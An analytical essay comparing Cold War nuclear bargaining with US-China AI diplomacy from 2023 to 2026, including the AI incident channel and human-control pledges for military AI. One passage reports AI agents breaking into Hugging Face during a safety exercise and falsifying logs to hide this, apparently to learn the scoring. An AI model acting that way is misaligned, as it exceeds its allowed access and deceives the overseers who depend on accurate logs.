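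Gorbachev asked Reagan for a meeting, and they met in Reykjavik in October 1986. Gorbachev offered to halve strategic weapons, the long-range forces the two countries aimed at each other, and to remove all American and Soviet medium-range missiles from Europe. In return, he wanted both countries to stay in the ABM Treaty for ten years and confine work on space-based defences to the laboratory. The two leaders even discussed abolishing nuclear weapons.

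Reagan refused to limit testing of his missile shield, the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), to the laboratory. As Savranskaya and Blanton (2006) show in *The Reykjavik File*, he saw the shield as insurance against a madman who might keep or build missiles after everyone else had disarmed, and compared it to keeping gas masks after a ban on chemical weapons. Gorbachev thought the shield could make an American first strike possible, and the fewer missiles he had left, the more easily it could stop them. His fear of SDI led him to offer large cuts, but also made those cuts too dangerous unless Reagan accepted limits on SDI.

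Reagan offered to share missile defense technology with the Soviet Union. Gorbachev replied that the United States would not even share milking machines. Gorbachev had good reason to doubt the offer, since Reagan had little more than two years left in office and could not bind whoever was president when the system was ready. A Soviet adviser said that the American proposals required "an exceptional level of trust".

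The two sides disagreed even about what Gorbachev had asked for. He said publicly that he had asked Reagan only to keep SDI at the research stage, not to end it. In *National Security Decision Directive 260*, published by the Office of the Historian, Reagan wrote that the Soviet package was aimed at killing the programme.

By 30 October Soviet leaders were ready to allow some tests outside the laboratory, though not in space. This came too late, because a scandal over secret arms sales to Iran was about to weaken Reagan, and his generals objected to the cost of replacing nuclear missiles with conventional forces. But in 1987 Gorbachev stopped tying an agreement on medium-range missiles to SDI. That December the two leaders signed a treaty eliminating all their ground-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, with on-site inspections.

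### What the cases have in common

| Feared change | Time leaders thought they had | Main offer | What the other side could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet bomb | Estimates from 4 to 20 years | International control of atomic energy | Mines and plants, but only with inspectors inside the country |
| Chinese bomb | One or two years, as of July 1963 | To Moscow, joint action; to Beijing, almost nothing | Buildings seen from the air, but not reliably what they made |
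| American missile shield | More than 20 years, as of 1986 | Deep cuts in nuclear weapons | Missiles and tests in space, but not laboratory research |

In these three cases, states did not make better offers when they had less time. American leaders had the least time in the Chinese case, and they used it to plan attacks and look for partners. The boldest offers came at Reykjavik, where the feared weapon was decades away. Three cases are too few to establish a pattern, and Washington's refusal to recognise the government in Beijing may also have discouraged offers. But having more time does make it easier to disarm in stages and to recover from a failed meeting.

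The agreements of 1972 and 1987 covered radars and missiles, which satellites or inspectors could find and count. This supports the view that states should begin with what they can verify. Better verification would not necessarily have saved the other deals, however. By November 1946 both sides had accepted some form of inspection, but they still disagreed about who would disarm first. At Reykjavik they disagreed about what the United States would be allowed to build.

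Diplomacy was sometimes fast. Oppenheimer's group produced its plan for international control in about two months, and the Reykjavik summit took place less than four weeks after Gorbachev proposed it. But the two sides took another 14 months to sign the missile treaty, and then more than three years to destroy the missiles. Governments that expected superintelligence within two years might have time to reach an agreement but not to carry it out at that pace.

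None of the three cases ended in a preventive attack, so they can't show what determines whether an expected shift in power leads to war. Fear of a weapons programme can lead to an attack, as the invasion of Iraq shows. The United States and the Soviet Union were also unusually dangerous countries to attack, and China was large and had a nuclear-armed ally until its split with Moscow.

Most of the differences between AI and these cases make bargaining harder. Everyone had seen what the bomb did to Hiroshima, but leaders would have to negotiate over superintelligence before anyone had seen it. Governments also ran the nuclear programmes and could order them to stop, whereas private companies do most AI development.

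Zaidi and Dafoe add that extra nuclear weapons are worth much less once a state can retaliate after any attack, and that AI has no obvious comparable point. Truman could accept a Soviet bomb partly because the United States still had more than 100 of its own. A government that expected its rival to gain a decisive strategic advantage would have less reason to think it could safely come second.

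## The United States and China, 2023 to 2026: from alarm to talks

Many American officials describe AI as a contest in which second place would be a disaster. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI, as Rendall and colleagues recount. President Trump says that whoever wins AI wins, and his administration says it wants global AI dominance. In May 2026 Aalok Mehta, an AI policy researcher in Washington, told the Los Angeles Times that almost no American policymakers supported formal talks with China on governing AI. He said they thought the winner would take everything, so the United States had to speed up.

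Four months later the two governments announced an official dialogue on AI. Neither has agreed to slow down, and it isn't obvious why they decided to talk.

### Does China think it is in a race?

Xi Jinping talks about AI very differently from Trump. In November 2025 he proposed a world organisation to govern the technology and called it a "public good for the international community", according to Reuters' *China's Xi Uses APEC to Challenge US on AI, Trade* (2025). The following July he said that AI must always stay under human control and criticised countries that put their own security above everyone else's.

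Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is racing to superintelligence. They see nothing like the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race, and note that China isn't obviously speaking or acting in public as if it wants to get there first. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who thinks people linked to the United States invented and spread almost the whole story of a Chinese race for lasting dominance. Much of the lobbying comes from American technology companies, which gain from it.

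China's government promotes mainly the use of AI in industry. In December 2026 a Chinese official said that over 30% of large manufacturers were using it and that the country had developed more than 400 models of humanoid robot, according to TRT Haber's *Çin'in yapay zeka endüstrisinin büyüklüğü 180 milyar doları aştı*. Scott Kennedy, a China specialist, told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese see several races where Americans see one.

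But the same official also promised to prepare for brain-inspired AI and "world models", which sound more like research towards general intelligence. Rendall and colleagues themselves cite an October 2025 NBC News report that people in China were starting to talk about superintelligence. Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department under President Biden, doubts that China is uninterested in AGI. He says it is behind because it lacks computing power. Leaders of China's top AI companies have publicly complained about the shortage, and some have said they may never catch up.

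A country short of chips and money would focus on cheap, practical AI whether or not it wanted superintelligence, so China's present behaviour can't show which is the case. Its chip purchases are slightly better evidence. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that China was ordering few of Nvidia's H200 chips, the best it could buy under an American licence, because it was trying to build its own. He thought Chinese chips were probably many years behind, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. A government that expected superintelligence to decide its contest with the United States within two years would probably buy every chip it could get. Beijing seems to expect a longer contest, or to fear dependence on American suppliers more than losing time.

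The licences also raise doubts about whether the United States is really racing. As Rendall and colleagues point out, a government in a race would be unlikely to sell H200 chips to its rival.

### Woodside, Geneva and Lima

The United States and China held their first high-level talks on the dangers of AI in November 2023, when Biden and Xi met in Woodside, California. Xi seemed serious about setting up an emergency channel, according to the Los Angeles Times.

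Their officials followed up in Geneva in May 2024, and the meeting went badly. Four people who attended told the newspaper that the Chinese delegation dismissed American worries about runaway AI as academic. The delegation soon turned the conversation to export controls, which Beijing saw as another attempt to hold China back. The newspaper names only American officials, so this may be only the American version. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said that the Chinese naturally suspect a trap whenever Americans propose limits on a capability.

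The White House said that Biden and Xi, meeting in Lima that November, had "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", and the official Chinese summary made the same point, according to Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes*. China had never said this before. But Xi also used the meeting to attack American export controls, as KIOS's *Biden and Xi take a first step to limit AI* (2024) reports.

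The Lima understanding was a statement of principle with no means of verifying compliance. It was fairly easy to accept, since neither government had shown any wish to let AI launch its missiles. Sullivan valued it mainly as a sign that the two countries could agree on anything about AI. He urged the incoming Trump team to continue the talks, but they didn't seem particularly interested.

### Mythos and the Beijing summit

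Attitudes in Washington changed in the spring of 2026, when Anthropic revealed a model called Mythos. People in government and industry saw it as an unprecedented cyberweapon that could break into government databases, banks and health systems. American officials told the Los Angeles Times that alarm in both capitals had led to quiet discussions about an emergency channel before Trump's visit to Beijing in May.

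The two countries may have been alarmed about different things. American officials worried about what hackers or an uncontrolled model could do. Remler said many Chinese technologists were impressed by Mythos "to the point of despair", which sounds more like fear of falling behind.

In Beijing, the two presidents agreed to launch an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* The Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) reported that by 21 July officials were planning a first meeting for September.

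The two sides disagreed about who needed the talks. According to Asia Times (2026), Chinese state media and commentators said Washington had asked for the talks because it feared China was gaining the upper hand. China had just signed AI partnerships with 28 countries at a conference in Shanghai.

### Runaway agents and an incident channel

In July 2026 nearly 700 AI agents built on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a safety exercise. They falsified logs to hide their actions, according to Reuters reporting cited by VOA, the US government's international broadcaster. METR later found that the agents' actions seemed aimed mainly at learning how the exercise was scored. Australia then disclosed that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health portal.

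The governments had already agreed to talk two months before the break-in, so the break-in can't have started the process. But it gave them a concrete example of what had sounded academic in Geneva. Before the September summit, Bessent said the two sides had discussed a formal way to warn each other about risks such as unruly AI agents and cyberattacks by non-state groups, according to Arab48's *واشنطن وبكين تفتحان قناة اتصال لحوادث "الذكاء الفائق"* (2026).

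Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng led the first dialogue that month, just before Xi's visit to Washington. China's commerce ministry said the dialogue was part of the two countries' economic and trade consultations, according to the Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

Trump and Xi then agreed to continue the dialogue and to set up a channel for AI incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' texts, which are nearly the same in substance. The two governments' later accounts of the November meeting in Shenzhen differ more.

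| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks (September) | US-China Super Intelligence Dialogue | China-US AI Dialogue |
| Purpose of the talks (September) | To exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
| Next exchange (September) | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Human control (November) | Humans take part in any military decision, and AI takes no major military action by itself | The two countries should prevent security risks and keep AI under human control |

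The White House also said that both sides had agreed to use Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence". The Chinese text went on saying AI.

The governments disagree more seriously about who should make the rules. Three days after the summit, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman called the dialogue an important path but said the United Nations should be the main channel for governing AI, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). Trump opposes any global regulation of AI.

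Neither text limits what either country may build, and neither provides for inspections. Trump ruled out both when he described the agreement to reporters. He said the United States would not be "putting on brakes" and would not open up its AI to China while it was ahead, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

Even the channel was still mostly an idea in mid-November. Nobody had said publicly who would staff it or what would happen after a warning, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents. The two governments would then need to agree on which incidents to share with each other.

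If it works, the channel could prevent a dangerous mistake. In RAND's war game about a cyberattack on the United States, players couldn't tell whether China had ordered the attack or lost control of its AI. A quick, believable warning from Beijing would have helped. But a government that reports an accident also reveals something about how capable its unreleased AI is. Triolo thinks the channel's survival depends on how well the two sides protect such information.

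### Shenzhen and the missing meeting

On 10 November Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) by the Russian state outlet Sputnik. This is close to the joint safety research that Rendall and colleagues recommend, which they think might succeed even if attempts to restrict AI fail.

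Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Earlier that day Trump had told Asia-Pacific leaders that he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" (Daily Sabah, *Trump says US against 'globalist regulation' of AI in any form*). After the meeting he said that both presidents wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes". The next day he said they had agreed on some "joint guardrails" (Frudd 2026, *Bessent*), but he did not say what these were.

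Bessent was more specific, saying the presidents had agreed that humans should take part in any military decision AI makes, and that AI should not carry out "major military actions" autonomously. No written statement from the talks includes this, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. The Chinese foreign ministry mentioned human control of AI but no restrictions on military systems, according to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*.

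One half of Bessent's description covers every military decision, but the other covers only major actions. It is unclear whether a commander would have to approve each strike or could approve a whole operation at once. The difference matters because both armed forces want to move faster. In September the Pentagon announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, and VOA quotes an analyst who says China's army wants AI to help it decide faster than its enemies.

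The next round of the official dialogue was due to follow on 27 November, according to UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. By 5 December neither government appeared to have announced that it had taken place or published any result. The difference between the two versions of the September text may matter here, because Washington promised an exchange "by" November and could count the conversation in Shenzhen as that exchange. Officials may also have met quietly or postponed the meeting.

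### What brought them to the table?

Fear of accidents and cyberattacks best explains what the two governments agreed to. Interest in an emergency channel revived after Mythos, and officials talked about unruly AI agents and hackers. A channel for reporting incidents is a sensible response to these dangers, but it doesn't address a shift in power, because a country can report every accident promptly and still build superintelligence first.

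The governments' published texts on AI don't mention limits on chips, training runs or the size of the American lead. If fear of a decisive lead had driven the talks, the governments should at least have discussed such limits. In September Trump complained that "they want to stop our progress", but CBS News doesn't make clear whether he meant the Chinese or someone else, so the remark is weak evidence that China asked for limits.

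That fear is easier to see when the United States acts alone. On 16 November, three days before the presidents met in Shenzhen, the Commerce Department further restricted Chinese access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in foreign data centres. Bessent called the competition and the military understanding "two very different" matters. He said the United States was ahead in AI and had to stay there.

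Ordinary summit diplomacy might explain the talks without much fear of either kind. The White House fact sheet on Xi's September visit, which Tulsa Today's *Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) reprints, also covers fentanyl ingredients, tariffs on $30 billion of goods, coal exports and two giant pandas for Atlanta. Leaders who meet often need things to announce, and an exchange of views is easy to agree to. CSIS's *Unpacking President Trump’s Visit to China* (2026) interprets Xi's talk of "strategic stability" in May as an attempt to extend the trade truce and prevent new tariffs and export controls. The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) reports that in December Trump and Xi were preparing for their fourth meeting of the year, and that their armed forces were also talking more often.

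But Trump and Xi also met in South Korea in 2025. They agreed on a one-year truce over trade and technology controls, and no AI dialogue followed. By the time they met in Beijing, Mythos had appeared. One comparison can't prove much, especially as relations had also improved between the two meetings. Still, it suggests that the alarm put AI on the agenda and the summits gave officials a deadline to agree on something. The summits may also explain why the officials settled for so little.

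### A lead that China thinks it can close

Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the September agreement may already be close to the most the relationship allows. He says the United States is ahead but China is close enough to believe it can catch up, which makes limits unattractive to both.

The leader sees a limit as throwing away its lead. Even the follower may oppose one if it expects to overtake the leader, because a limit could leave it permanently in second place.

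This kind of optimism can rule out a deal in the earlier example, where two states divide the future and each demands at least the square of its chance of winning. If Washington puts its chance at 80% and Beijing puts its own at 60%, they demand at least 64% and 36%, which leaves nothing to bargain over. If Beijing accepted that its chance was only 20%, it would settle for 4%, and the two could bargain over the remaining 32%.

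Secrecy may keep the two governments' estimates of the American lead apart. Trump says the United States leads by at least a year and perhaps two, while the best public Chinese models are only some months behind. American officials may know about stronger models that companies haven't released. That knowledge would make Washington more confident, but it wouldn't make Beijing less confident unless Chinese spies had also found out about the models.

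The despair that Remler describes could therefore make a deal easier if it spread from Chinese laboratories to the government. It would also be dangerous, because a government that has lost hope of catching up has more reason to consider sabotage.

### Why Beijing suspects containment

Chinese officials have practical reasons to suspect that safety talks are another way to hold their country back. Washington has already used national security to justify blacklists and export controls. Before the September talks, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster warned that AI safety talks could become one more attempt to contain China's technological rise. Catherine Thorbecke discusses the warning in her Korea Times column *The art of not making an AI safety deal with China* (2026).

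The American government has done little to remove the suspicion. Bessent leads the dialogue, and his department helped write the November chip restrictions, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. A week before the Shenzhen meeting, China Daily's *中美在人工智能领域的对话与合作有利于管控风险* (2026) complained that Washington was calling for cooperation on AI while restricting high-tech exports to China. In December Elbridge Colby, a senior Pentagon official, said that the United States was "not pursuing the strangulation of China", but he also insisted on a favourable balance of power in the region. Chinese officials could reasonably believe that Americans are sincerely worried about runaway AI and also want to keep China behind.

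American negotiators are also suspicious. Washington now thinks that China's entry into the World Trade Organization, and a later agreement on cybersecurity, put American companies at a disadvantage. The Los Angeles Times describes a pattern in which Beijing wins concessions by saying it is behind. An American official who expects this will interpret a Chinese complaint about export controls as an opening bargaining position.

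These suspicions help explain why the governments chose an incident channel. It doesn't require either side to give up chips or slow its research, so a country would lose little if the other side had negotiated in bad faith. A cap on training would seem much riskier to China if it believed that Americans would cheat, and inspections would expose secrets that Trump has said he won't share.

Thorbecke thinks the talks should aim only to show each side what the other fears and how it is responding. China has some safety work to show. She cites the research group Concordia AI, which found that China's monthly output of papers on the safety of advanced AI rose by about 60% between June 2025 and April 2026. But only five of China's ten leading developers had published safety test results with any release in the past year.

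She also wants to keep the talks separate from trade, so that nobody exchanges chips for safety promises. That would protect the incident channel from tariff disputes. But a deal on limits might require linking the talks to trade, because access to chips is one of the few things Washington could offer that Beijing clearly wants. For now the dialogue remains part of the trade negotiations. The trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, so a tariff dispute could interrupt the AI talks before the channel is working.
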